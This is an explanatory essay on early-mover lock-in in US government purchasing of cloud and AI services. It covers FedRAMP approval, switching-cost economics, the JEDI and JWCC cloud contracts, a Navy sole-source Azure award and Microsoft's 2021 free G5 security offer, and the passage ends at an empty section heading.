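# Early-mover lock-in when governments pick the first few AI vendors

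## How governments approve and buy cloud and AI services, and why switching is costly

Government agencies rarely choose from all the AI services on the market. In the United States, a vendor must pass a security review before federal staff may put government data into its product, and the agency needs a contract to pay for it. Getting approval and a contract takes time and money, so only a few vendors have both in the early years of a new technology. Economists call it lock-in when a buyer stays with a supplier because switching would cost more than the better alternative is worth. In early-mover lock-in, buyers stay with the vendors that were first to get approval and a contract.

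A government's first choice of AI vendors matters to the extent that replacing them later is expensive. Most of the expense comes from redoing security paperwork, reconnecting old databases, and retraining staff who know one product well. Most AI services that agencies buy are cloud services, which run on the vendor's servers, so the American procedure for approving cloud services helps explain the expense.

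### One service, two agencies

Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has reviewed the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can rely on the result. On the traditional route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, a company that sells a chatbot for drafting letters and has no federal customers first looks for an agency that wants the product enough to sponsor it. The company documents its security controls and hires an outside assessor to test them. An official at the sponsoring agency reads the resulting package and, if satisfied, signs an authorization to operate, the agency's formal decision to accept the security risk of using a system. FedRAMP then checks the package and lists the service on a public Marketplace.

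How much the company must show depends on the data. A federal standard sorts systems by the damage a breach would do, and FedRAMP adopted its three levels: Low for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm. In May 2026 these became Classes B, C and D. FedRAMP (2026) has also opened an entry-level Class A, which a vendor can qualify for with a common private-sector audit report. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the vendor has 12 months to start moving it to a higher class. At the same time, FedRAMP began to call its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), people had confused FedRAMP's approval with the authorization to operate, which only an agency can grant.

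When a second agency wants the same chatbot, its duties come from the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, particularly the U.S. Code section *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*. The agency must check whether a FedRAMP authorization already exists and, as far as practicable, use the assessments in it, which the law presumes are adequate. However, an agency head can find a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package provides, an agency that finds the package deficient must record why, and the agency stays responsible for the security of its own systems. The section lapses on December 23, 2027, unless Congress extends it. In its rules on agency use, FedRAMP (2026) forbids agencies to demand extra material from an approved vendor unless the agency head or a delegate determines that need and notifies FedRAMP. Reusing an authorization spares the second agency the testing,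 but it must still complete its own authorization to operate.

Reusing approvals makes it cheaper to move between two approved vendors, but it widens the gap between them and everyone else. The main hurdle for an outsider is the first approval, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023) cited reports as saying often took six to 12 months and more than $500,000. FedRAMP (2025) described longer waits at the start of fiscal year 2025, when a newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found a sponsor at all. Only a little more than 350 services had finished in 13 years. FedRAMP also quoted a July 2024 statement by the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, that several agencies sponsor none of the cloud services they use and rely on other departments' work. Those agencies can choose only from services that others have sponsored.

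FedRAMP then cleared its backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 131 new Rev5 authorizations, while agencies issued 350 reuse authorizations, between two and three for every new one. The total doesn't show how many of the 350 went to the same few products, and the public can no longer look it up because FedRAMP (2026) removed the reuse figures from its Marketplace in July 2026.

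The head start may be shorter than it looks, though. FedRAMP has opened a more automated route, called 20x, and will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects in its summary *Time for a Change* that Rev5 status will end by the end of 2028, so vendors approved under Rev5 will have to move to 20x. That route is still new, and FedRAMP announced its first full Class C approval on November 2, 2026.

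### Getting a contract

Even when a service has security approval, an agency still needs a contract to buy it. The quickest route is often the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing list of contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and also houses FedRAMP. GSA settles terms and prices with each vendor in advance, and an agency then places an order, usually after comparing a few vendors on the list.

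In a sole-source award, an agency gives a contract to one supplier without competition and must justify this in writing. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, describe a justification agencies could use for computers at the time, a supplier's "unique capability and experience", and an incumbent gains experience by holding the contract. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that the extent of competition among vendors, the value of the purchase, and long experience with the current vendor all affected whether agencies sole-sourced mainframes.

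Open competition may not dislodge an incumbent either. Garland (2025), a procurement specialist writing for the technology trade group NetChoice, calls some federal software tenders "zombie competitions", which incumbents win before they begin. The phrase comes from an interested party, but a standard economic argument supports it.

### What it costs to leave

In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment that fits only its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. An agency that switches vendors has to migrate data, get a new security approval, rebuild software and retrain staff.

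Sunk costs differ from switching costs. Suppose an agency has spent $4 million on its chatbot (all figures here are invented). It spent $1 million tidying an archive of documents, which any vendor's model can now read, and $3 million on connections, approvals and training that work with only one product. The whole $4 million is sunk because the agency cannot recover it whether it stays or switches, so having spent it is no reason to stay. The $3 million matters only because the agency would have to spend about that much again to switch vendors.

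Cabral and Greenstein point out that if the old system has no compatible successor, even from its own maker, the agency must pay for conversion whichever vendor it picks, so this expense does not favor the incumbent. Customers of an AI vendor that retires a model are in a similar position, because they must retest their work on a replacement whether or not they switch vendors.

The size of the incumbent's advantage follows from simple arithmetic. Let the incumbent charge p a year and an equally good rival r. The agency needs the service for T more years, and leaving costs S, once. Staying costs pT in total and leaving costs rT + S, so the agency does better to stay as long as

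p ≤ r + S/T.

The incumbent can therefore charge up to S/T a year more than its rival and keep the customer. In the invented case, S, the cost of moving, is $3 million. Suppose T is three years, and either vendor can supply the service for $2 million a year, which is what the rival charges. S/T is then $1 million, so the incumbent can charge just under $3 million a year. Over the three years, the agency would pay almost $9 million to stay and $9 million to leave, made up of $6 million for the service and $3 million for the move.

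A better rival reduces the premium the incumbent can charge. If the rival's product is worth $400,000 a year more to the agency, the incumbent can add only $600,000 a year. Once the rival's advantage passes $1 million a year, the agency leaves, so switching costs that would hold a customer for a decade in a slow-moving market may not hold one in a fast-moving market. The premium also depends on how far ahead the agency plans. For an agency that plans ten years ahead, the same $3 million supports a premium of only $300,000 a year. An agency that must pay the full $3 million from this year's budget, and gets no credit for later savings, behaves as if its planning horizon, T, were one year.

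Vendors can work this out before the first contract, and it changes how they bid. Farrell and Klemperer set out the logic in a model with two identical vendors, one customer and two periods, in which neither vendor can promise its future price. Supplying the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching costs s. In the second period the vendor that made the first sale charges c₂ + s. Being the incumbent is thus worth s, and competition to become the incumbent pushes the first price down to c₁ − s, below cost. Over both periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, just what it would have paid if switching were free. (Their model has one period left after the first sale. Dividing the premium over T years is a small extension of it.)

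The model predicts that each vendor would give up as much as $3 million to win the invented agency's first contract. If the first year costs $2 million to supply, the price falls to minus $1 million, meaning the vendor pays the agency to take the chatbot. Real prices tend to stop around zero, as with the one-dollar offers that AI companies made to federal agencies in 2025. If the price can't go below zero, the agency gets a $2 million discount at the start and pays a $3 million premium afterwards, so it ends up $1 million worse off than if switching were free.

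The discount depends on having rivals at the start. If only one vendor has security approval when the agency wants to buy, the agency can end up paying a high price in the first year as well as the premium later. This combined effect of approval requirements and switching costs is probably the best economic reason to care how many vendors are approved early. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them, though they add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

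### Terms other than price

Switching costs let an incumbent offer worse terms as well as charge more. Suppose the invented vendor charges $2.4 million a year instead of $3 million but refuses to share its records of security incidents, which the agency would pay $500,000 a year to have. Staying then costs the agency, in effect, $2.9 million a year. Leaving costs $3 million a year, with the bill for moving spread over three years, so the agency stays and goes without the records.

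Each side in a contract negotiation has an outside option, which is what it can fall back on if they reach no agreement. An agency with another approved vendor ready to start has a good outside option, so it can insist on audits, prompt notice of incidents, or testing an updated model before staff use it. An agency without an alternative can still ask for these terms, but the vendor has little reason to agree. Safety leverage, the power to make the other side accept conditions on safety or use, belongs to the side that could more easily walk away. Farrell and Klemperer write about prices and compatibility, so applying their reasoning to safety terms is an inference, though a small one.

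Lock-in can also bind the vendor. Farrell and Klemperer note that the supplier sometimes bears the cost of forming a new relationship. An AI company might build a separate government version of its product, get its engineers cleared for secret work and plan its revenue around one large department. The department may then demand that the company drop a usage restriction, meaning a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of its model. The company has to weigh that restriction against income it may not be able to replace. The balance can shift during a contract. The vendor is most exposed after it has built the government version but before payments have covered the cost, and the agency is most exposed once its daily work runs on the product.

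The financial side of lock-in has a textbook remedy. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits the other's dependence after signing. Farrell and Klemperer explain that it can be efficient to let this happen and pay the likely victim in advance, which is roughly what an introductory discount does. It is much less clear that a discount can make up for missing incident reports, because it goes to the agency's budget office rather than to the people whose data leaks.

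### What happened with mainframes

The closest direct evidence on the strength of incumbency in real government purchasing is old and comes from mainframes, the large central computers that agencies used for records, payments and calculations. Greenstein found that agencies tended to buy again from the vendor they already had (*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, RAND Journal of Economics, 1993). The full estimates are in the 1990 working paper, *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*. Greenstein reconstructed purchases from 1972 to 1983 by comparing the government's computer inventories from one year to the next. The sample covered five vendors (Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Sperry-Univac) and included offices that had machines from a single maker, or none, before the purchase. It contained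 559 to 613 purchases, depending on how Greenstein treated two makers that had quit the business.

Greenstein then fitted a multinomial logit, a statistical model of how each factor shifts the odds that a buyer picks one option over another. The factors included whether a vendor already had a system in the office, how much money and computing capacity the office had put into that vendor, and buyer traits such as military branch and desired machine size. In the simplest version, having a system in place multiplied a vendor's odds of winning the next purchase by about 5.6. The size of the earlier investment predicted little. One explanation Greenstein offers is that the main costs were one-time costs of setting up an operating system and training people, so a small installation discouraged switching about as much as a large one. If the same is true of AI, a cheap pilot could help a vendor win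 later purchases nearly as much as a big contract would.

In private industry, about 90 percent of IBM's customers bought IBM again. At federal offices that had only IBM machines, the figure was 56 percent, compared with 84 percent for Honeywell and 73 percent for Univac. Greenstein thought that incompatibility between IBM's old and new machines and bias against IBM probably both played a part, with incompatibility the larger one. A large share of the IBM offices still had the old 1400 series, whose programs did not carry over well to IBM's newer 360 and 370 families. Offices with no 360 or 370 behaved almost as if they had no incumbent, while offices that had one stayed with IBM about as often as other vendors' customers stayed with theirs. Many people blamed IBM's low federal figure on Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, whose 1965 law governed federal computer buying and who, they believed,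 favored IBM's competitors.

The study cannot show why offices stayed, because a customer that finds leaving too expensive makes the same purchase as one that is content. Greenstein writes that no one can truly identify the degree of lock-in from such data. Farrell and Klemperer cite the result as a sign that switching costs mattered a good deal. The working paper is more cautious, because any switching costs that grew with the size of an installation should have appeared in the estimates, and they did not.

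Cabral and Greenstein used a theoretical model to ask whether a government should count switching costs when it compares bids. In the 1970s the GSA, which picked the winner of most large computer purchases, was widely believed to ignore these costs, and agencies complained of needless switching. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined six cases and concluded that counting the costs would have changed the outcome in two. The GSA adopted a policy of estimating switching costs before each purchase, and officials typically added the estimate to the bids of incompatible vendors.

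In the model, two vendors each already serve some of the offices, and one has lower costs than the other. If the GSA ignores switching costs, the low-cost vendor wins every office by pricing just under its competitor's cost. If offices count their switching costs, that vendor can raise its price by the full switching cost in the offices it already serves. So when nearly every office already uses the low-cost vendor, ignoring switching costs saves the government the average switching cost per office, and hardly any office has to move. When most offices use the high-cost vendor, ignoring switching costs makes them all go through an expensive switch, and the government does better by counting those costs. Counting only part of the switching cost can also be the best policy. In one numerical example, with the offices split evenly between the two vendors, the government did best by counting about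 a fifth of it.

If the agency in this example could commit to ignoring its $3 million switching cost, the incumbent would have to lower its price to about $2 million a year. That commitment is hard to make credible. A vendor that expects the agency to back down will keep its premium, and an agency that does not back down may have to switch. The GSA could make a credible commitment in the 1970s because it chose the winner, while other offices used the machines. Offices tied to a costlier vendor then paid for moves they had not wanted, which may be why they complained. Whether their complaints justified the change of policy depended on whether the big incumbents of the time, such as IBM and Univac, had lower or higher costs than the newcomers. Cabral and Greenstein found no sign in the records of the debate that anyone had considered this question.

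## Cloud contracts at the CIA and the Pentagon, 2013 to 2025

In February 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) signed a contract that made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the single cloud supplier for all the US intelligence agencies. The contract could run for ten years, with a $600 million ceiling on the base period. AWS had to build and run a copy of its public cloud on government premises.

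The CIA chose AWS over IBM even though it put AWS's price at $148.1 million and IBM's at $93.9 million, according to the Court of Federal Claims in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013). The CIA rated AWS's proposal far better, and the official who made the choice expected it to make the cloud easier to start using, so that more people would adopt it.

IBM protested the award to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which also hears such protests. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), GAO upheld two of IBM's complaints, one about how the CIA had compared prices and the other about a security term. The CIA had asked bidders to certify that they would keep any software they supplied free of viruses. After choosing AWS, but before signing, it agreed to limit this promise to software that AWS itself developed and provided. GAO thought this relaxed a material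 requirement only for AWS. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, thought the clause redundant. It also found that IBM had never had a chance of winning, so neither error had harmed it, and in October 2013 it let the award stand.

The virus clause may have mattered little in practice. Still, AWS got it narrowed when the CIA's alternatives included IBM's bid, which the CIA had rated high-risk. A buyer in that position probably has little leverage over safety terms.

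The contract gave AWS a customer for classified data centers. eWeek reported that AWS opened a top-secret region, a group of data centers physically separate from its public cloud, in 2014, and added one for secret data in 2017. By then AWS was the only commercial cloud provider claiming to handle federal data at every level of classification, according to FedScoop's *AWS Secret Region 'game changing' for intelligence community, CIA official says*. A rival that wanted to match it had to find another such customer or build the data centers without one.

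### The Pentagon's plan for a single cloud

In September 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the Pentagon to adopt cloud computing faster. The department then had more than 600 separate cloud projects. Its planners wanted one contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), to cover unclassified, secret and top-secret work and to host 80 percent of the department's applications. The contract would be worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

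In *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims quoted notes from an early planning meeting recording that the Secretary of Defense and the deputy were "afraid of vendor lock in". The same notes advised against specifying a single vendor because companies already working for the department would take it badly. When the program office compared the options in April 2018, its analysis no longer included the concern about lock-in. The office saw no disadvantage in choosing one provider, which it concluded would fully meet seven of its eight objectives and partly meet the eighth. It concluded that several providers would fully meet only four.

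When the Pentagon asked vendors for their views, Oracle, Microsoft, IBM and Google all argued against relying on a single provider. AWS argued that one provider would make systems more consistent and easier to maintain, though it granted that several awards might draw fewer bid protests. Each company's advice matched its interests at the time, since AWS had the most classified experience and the best chance of winning a single award.

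The contract did protect the Pentagon on price. The winner could not charge more for a new unclassified service than its public U.S. price plus any fees agreed in the contract, and it had to pass on public price cuts within 45 days. Lock-in would have raised the Pentagon's bill less than in the invented chatbot example, because the vendor could not raise the Pentagon's prices without also raising them for customers who could leave. Classified services could cost more.

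A bidder had to pass seven pass-or-fail tests, called "gates", to be considered. One required the Pentagon's expected unclassified use to be less than half of the vendor's existing commercial use. Timothy Van Name, an official who helped design the gates, explained that the vendor needed spare capacity for a war or disaster, and enough other customers to keep it innovating. The Pentagon measured commercial use in January and February 2018, before it published the draft rules in March, so that nobody could adjust the figures, which also meant that a vendor's later growth did not count.

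Gate 1.2 decided Oracle's case. It required at least three existing data centers in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, with services that met FedRAMP's Moderate level. The April 2018 draft required the services to be "FedRAMP Moderate compliant", but the final version that July required FedRAMP's board or a federal agency to have authorized them already. A company could therefore no longer qualify by building to the standard on its own, because it also needed the government's cooperation. Bidding closed within four months of the final version, less time than an authorization usually took, so a vendor that started in July had little hope of finishing.

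### Why Oracle lost

Oracle did not have the required authorization when bids were due. It sued over that requirement and over the decision to hire only one vendor, and it was right about the second. Congress generally forbids the Pentagon to give one vendor an open-ended ordering contract worth more than about $112 million unless a senior official finds that one of four exceptions applies. Under Secretary Ellen Lord relied on the exception for contracts that fix the price of each task. But JEDI let the vendor add new services for ten years, at prices nobody could know at the start. The Court of Federal Claims held that the exception did not fit, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (2020).

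Oracle lost anyway, because a company that protests a contract must show that the government's error cost it a substantial chance of winning. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon would have required FedRAMP Moderate, its minimum for its least sensitive data, however many vendors it hired. The trial judge wrote that security concerns would "ratchet up, not down" with several vendors. Oracle would therefore have failed the requirement in a lawful competition too, so the unlawful decision had not harmed it. IBM's protest against the CIA had failed on the same ground.

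Oracle objected that the Pentagon, not a court, should decide what the Pentagon would have required in a competition it never held. Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave. The Federal Circuit replied that a court need not send a decision back when the agency would clearly have reached the same result, and it saw no clear error in the trial judge's finding. Oracle's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021) raised the same objection before the Supreme Court.

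The appeals judges also rejected the argument that Gate 1.2 was an improper entry test. They compared it to requiring an airline bidding for emergency military flights to have enough certified pilots when it bids. The JEDI winner would have to meet stricter security rules soon after the award. Van Name put the Moderate level at 325 requirements and the High level at about 145 more, so a company still working on Moderate would probably have missed the deadline for High.

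On appeal, Oracle said it now met the Moderate standard and asked to bid again. The judges held that events after the protest were irrelevant. In effect, the approvals that companies held on one date in 2018 determined which of them could compete for up to ten years of work.

The ruling also makes it hard to challenge other errors in a procurement once a gate has limited who can compete. According to Oracle, the Pentagon knew that only AWS and Microsoft could pass Gate 1.2. Those two could have shown that a single award hurt them, but each hoped to win the whole contract. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) found the gates reasonable and the single award lawful. Five months later, the Federal Circuit disagreed about the single award.

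### What the head start was worth

Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019, even though AWS had classified data centers. AWS protested, and in February 2020 a judge stopped the work, finding that AWS would probably show that the Pentagon had misjudged part of Microsoft's proposal. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021.

AWS did better at the National Security Agency (NSA), which in July 2021 gave it a contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and GAO found that the NSA's assessment of network delays had unfairly favored AWS, according to FedScoop's *NSA improperly assessed proposals for WildandStormy cloud procurement, says GAO*. The NSA had also objected that a Pentagon agency, rather than the NSA itself, authorized Microsoft's cloud, and it worried that its own requests might not get priority there. Approval from one part of the government therefore did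 not lead another to treat Microsoft as AWS's equal. The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose AWS again, according to Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022).

One loss and one win against the same rival are weak evidence about the effect of incumbency. Microsoft's success shows at least that a vendor with enough money and existing approvals could overcome AWS's lead in classified work. Oracle lacked the necessary approval, so its bid was never compared with the others.

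### Several suppliers on one contract

The CIA moved first, replacing the AWS contract in November 2020 with one that included AWS, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle (Eversden, 2020, *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors*). Earlier contract documents suggested a value in the "tens of billions", and a draft proposed a term of 15 years. The CIA would not confirm the vendors' names. It has also published no breakdown of spending, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies moved existing work off AWS or only placed new work elsewhere.

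The Pentagon followed in December 2022 with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract with AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle that has a $9 billion ceiling. Each company was guaranteed only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. To get more, they have to compete for task orders, the individual purchases that military offices make under the contract.

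Officials have described JWCC's growth by the full value of its orders, which assumes that each order runs its whole course. MeriTalk (2025) reported a total of $2.7 billion, about half of it for unclassified work, and an official later told DefenseScoop that it had passed $3 billion. The money committed is much less, about $1 billion in September 2026, according to data cited in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). AWS had 55 percent of that ($564 million) and Microsoft 28 percent ($291 million), leaving about 17 percent for Google and Oracle together.

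AWS and Microsoft, the two companies that Oracle had named as the only ones able to pass Gate 1.2, hold 83 percent of the money. Early approval is one explanation. Another is that they are also the largest cloud companies in the commercial market, which has no such gate. The totals do not separate new systems from old ones that were never moved, and that split would help distinguish between the two explanations.

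Individual orders do not always attract competition. The Missile Defense Agency gave AWS an order worth $398 million over two and a half years. A contract record reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) lists one bidder and gives no reason for the lack of others.

The Pentagon is now preparing a larger successor with more room for small and new companies. It has asked for offers on the main part, a contract worth up to $21.6 billion, according to GovConWire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*.

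### The Navy system that could not leave Azure

In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, used JWCC to buy directly from Microsoft without competition. It needed a new contract for a custom platform, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that 15 Navy organizations used for work such as weapons testing, wargaming and reporting on whether ships were ready to sail. NAVSEA gives its reasons for buying without competition in its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*.

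NAVSEA estimated that moving to another provider would take at least 36 months. It redacted its cost estimate before publication. Engineers would have to rebuild the platform "from the ground up" because it relied on Microsoft's own tools for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and running applications. Security officials would have to approve the new version, staff would need retraining, and the Navy would have to pay for both platforms until the move was complete. The tool that carried data between the unclassified and classified sides of the system was especially hard to replace. Other vendors had similar products, but NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's for its data types and volumes.

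The new order lasts one year, with options for two more. NAVSEA thought leaving would take at least three years, so even if it had started on the first day, it would have finished no earlier than the end of the order. An official who plans only to the end of the current order will therefore never find it worthwhile to start.

NAVSEA seems not to have held a competition among cloud providers for this platform. In 2021 a small business called G2OPs won the work in a competition reserved for small firms, and its service ran on Azure. When the arrangement ran into what NAVSEA called "unforeseen issues", the Navy could replace G2OPs but not Azure. The number of bidders at the start would have been a misleading measure of how easily the Navy could change clouds later.

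NAVSEA asked the other three JWCC vendors in April 2025. AWS, Google and Oracle each confirmed that it could not support the full system in its current configuration or in the time available. Their answers are evidence, but the question favored Microsoft because the current configuration consisted largely of Microsoft products. NAVSEA also had a reason to stress how hard leaving would be, since it was justifying a purchase without competition. Even if a move took half the estimated 36 months, it would still have run far past November 2025, when the old contract expired.

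NAVSEA promised to package its applications in open "containers", which bundle a program with the supporting software it needs so that it can run on different clouds. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) presented this as the Navy's answer to its dependence on Microsoft. Containers should make the applications easier to move, but they would not by themselves transfer security approvals or replace the tool that carries data between classification levels.

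### Do more vendors make a system easier to move?

JWCC removes one obstacle to changing clouds, because an office already has a contract with all four companies, but it does little about the others. The Department of Defense (2023) excluded migration services from the contract, so an office has to find help with the move elsewhere. In the Navy's case, the expensive parts were engineering and security approval, which would have cost about the same if JWCC had included 20 companies.

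Having several vendors helps more when an office is choosing a cloud for a new system, because AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle can all compete for it and the office has nothing to rebuild. The Department of the Navy made this choice easier in June 2026 by announcing task orders with all four companies through one central office. The Pentagon as a whole can therefore shift its growth away from a vendor that refuses its conditions, even though an office like NAVSEA cannot threaten to leave its vendor next year. The threat to shift growth works only if someone senior coordinates purchases across offices.

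JWCC also gives an office locked in to one vendor some protection on price. NAVSEA planned to check Microsoft's offer against its own estimate and the JWCC price catalog, which is based on commercial prices. The catalog offers no such benchmark for other terms, such as faster notice of security incidents. In the opinion essay *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) treat the Azure case as part of a wider dependence that extends to AI models on classified networks. They want the government to rebuild its own technical staff and accept the upfront cost. Those staff would shorten a move like NAVSEA's only if they were in place before the contract came up for renewal.

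### The case for one early supplier

Officials who wanted a single supplier had serious reasons. In 2017 Teresa Smetzer, then the CIA's director of digital futures, credited the AWS contract with giving all 16 intelligence agencies a common set of tools at every classification level. Agencies that share a platform can exchange data without building a bridge between clouds, which the NAVSEA case shows can be hard to replace.

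JEDI's contracting officer similarly argued that using several clouds would give the Pentagon more connections to protect and more products to train people on, and would scatter data that analysts wanted to pool. She also argued that a vendor sure of the whole contract would offer better prices and spend more on classified facilities, because it could expect to earn the money back.

Coordinating several clouds also costs money. After choosing five vendors, the CIA sought another company to manage services across them, and Bloomberg Government's *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract* estimated that work at $1 billion to $5 billion over up to seven years. The program would be many times larger than the old AWS contract, so this estimate does not show that a single supplier would have been cheaper overall.

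Single-award cloud contracts have a mixed record on speed. The CIA signed with AWS in February 2013, the court cleared the last protest that October, and the top-secret region opened the next year. The Pentagon also chose a single award in 2017, spent about four years on JEDI, and canceled it. It signed JWCC more than five years after Shanahan's order. A winner-take-all contract gives every loser a reason to sue, and the companies competing for JEDI's $10 billion could afford to. AWS had warned the Pentagon that a single award might bring more protests, and it later filed the protest that stopped work on JEDI.

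## Microsoft's free security upgrades for US agencies, 2021

In 2021 Microsoft expanded its federal business without the competitive bidding that the CIA and the Pentagon had used to choose their cloud suppliers. It gave agencies up to a year's free use of its more expensive security software, sent consultants to install it, and began charging once the free period ended. Microsoft called this the White House Offer internally. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported on the offer in November 2024, using interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it, most of them anonymous, and documents that included a proposal to place consultants at an agency. Microsoft disputes the motives these people describe but has confirmed the main terms.

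### From a breach to an offer

The offer grew out of the SolarWinds breach, discovered in late 2020. Russian state hackers had used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from several agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Federal employees used Windows, Word, Outlook and Excel under Microsoft licenses, and many had a cheaper grade called G3. Only the top grade, G5, included the advanced security tools, some of which might have alerted agencies to the intrusion and helped them investigate it. G5's retail price is nearly 60 percent higher than G3's. In February 2021 members of Congress accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security.

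Microsoft soon announced a free one-year trial of a single tool, Advanced Audit, for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies signed up than Microsoft had wanted. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned".

In May President Biden ordered agencies to strengthen their defenses. Around then Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for an initiative to announce at a White House summit in August. The administration wanted Microsoft to include the advanced tools in the licenses agencies already had, and to deliver its products with the most secure settings switched on. Microsoft would not give the tools away permanently, but it offered them free for a limited time, along with consultants to install them. At the summit its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in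 technical services.

The government asked Microsoft for a permanent improvement in safety and got a temporary discount. Its bargaining position was about as strong as it was likely to get, since it was one of Microsoft's largest customers and Senator Ron Wyden was urging it to "reevaluate its dependence" on the company. Microsoft's refusal doesn't prove lock-in, though, because any vendor would resist permanently giving up a 60 percent price difference.

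### What made the upgrade hard to reverse

Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to move agencies to G5. Officials objected to the price because they already paid other companies for some of the same protection. A free license removed that objection for a year, but agencies still had to install new software and retrain staff. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, told ProPublica that this work is why agencies often leave free products unused.

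Under the proposal that ProPublica saw, the consultants would work inside an agency, with government desks, phones and network access, to set up the products and train employees to use them. Former salespeople said the aim was to make the upgrade part of employees' daily routine before the renewal date.

The Advanced Audit trial and the later offer are the closest thing to a comparison of a free product with and without installers, but they also differed in other ways. The later offer covered a whole suite instead of one tool, came after the president's order, and had the White House's name attached, which salespeople used in their pitches. Still, Microsoft itself concluded that free software needed more help to spread, and it paid for that help.

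Salespeople also urged agencies to drop competing security products, saying G5 made them redundant. Microsoft internally called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said one upgrade could typically displace half a dozen or more vendors.

An invented example shows why installing G5 and removing other tools mattered more than the free year. Suppose an agency pays $100 per employee each year for G3 and $40 to other companies for security tools that overlap with G5's. G5 costs $160, which is $20 more than the agency pays now, so the agency turns it down. Then Microsoft installs G5 at no charge and the agency cancels the other tools. When the free year ends, prices are unchanged, but going back now means buying, installing and learning the old tools again. Over a three-year renewal, the old arrangement would save $60 per employee. If switching back costs more than that, the agency keeps a product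 it had rejected at the same price.

An agency that kept its old tools running through the trial, at a duplicate cost of $40, could have gone back to them cheaply. An official looking only at that year's budget would have seen the $40 as a waste, as the salespeople argued.

### Who renewed, and why

The former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, moved to paid G5 licenses when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same. Sondhi now works for Trellix, a competitor that lost federal business after the offer, and so has an interest in how the offer is portrayed.

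Neither Microsoft nor the government appears to have published a list of the agencies that renewed or the sums they paid. In a 2025 follow-up, ProPublica put the resulting sales in the billions of dollars without breaking them down. Some of that money would have come from Azure, because G5 customers were expected to buy more products that ran on Azure and were billed by usage.

The Pentagon's complete renewal could reflect strong lock-in or satisfaction with the product, the same ambiguity as with Greenstein's mainframe buyers. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but would not say which. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said officials chose G5 because they "knew it worked". Faehl said agencies had wrongly thought their security was sufficient before SolarWinds, and that they kept the upgrades because the upgrades performed well.

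Two pieces of evidence point the other way. First, a Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which Pentagon offices would become paying customers after the trial, according to three people who worked in sales, so the company expected the trial to lead to sales. Microsoft calls forecasting routine, and it is. Second, in 2024 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs computing for the Pentagon, gave Microsoft a $5.2 million order for new IT services without letting other companies compete. In a justification quoted by ProPublica, the agency said it was buying more from Microsoft because switching would mean "additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts", though the order was not for the G5 upgrade itself.

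In fiscal year 2021, which ended a month after the summit, Microsoft already ranked first among software vendors by the amount that 24 large agencies paid, with 31.3 percent, according to FedScoop's *Software license purchases need better agency tracking, GAO says*. Adobe came second with about 10 percent. The GAO audit covered in the article also found that when a license bundles several products, agencies may not know how much anyone uses each one. Without that information, an agency can't easily tell at renewal whether it needs all of G5 or only part of it.

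### What auditors found at other agencies

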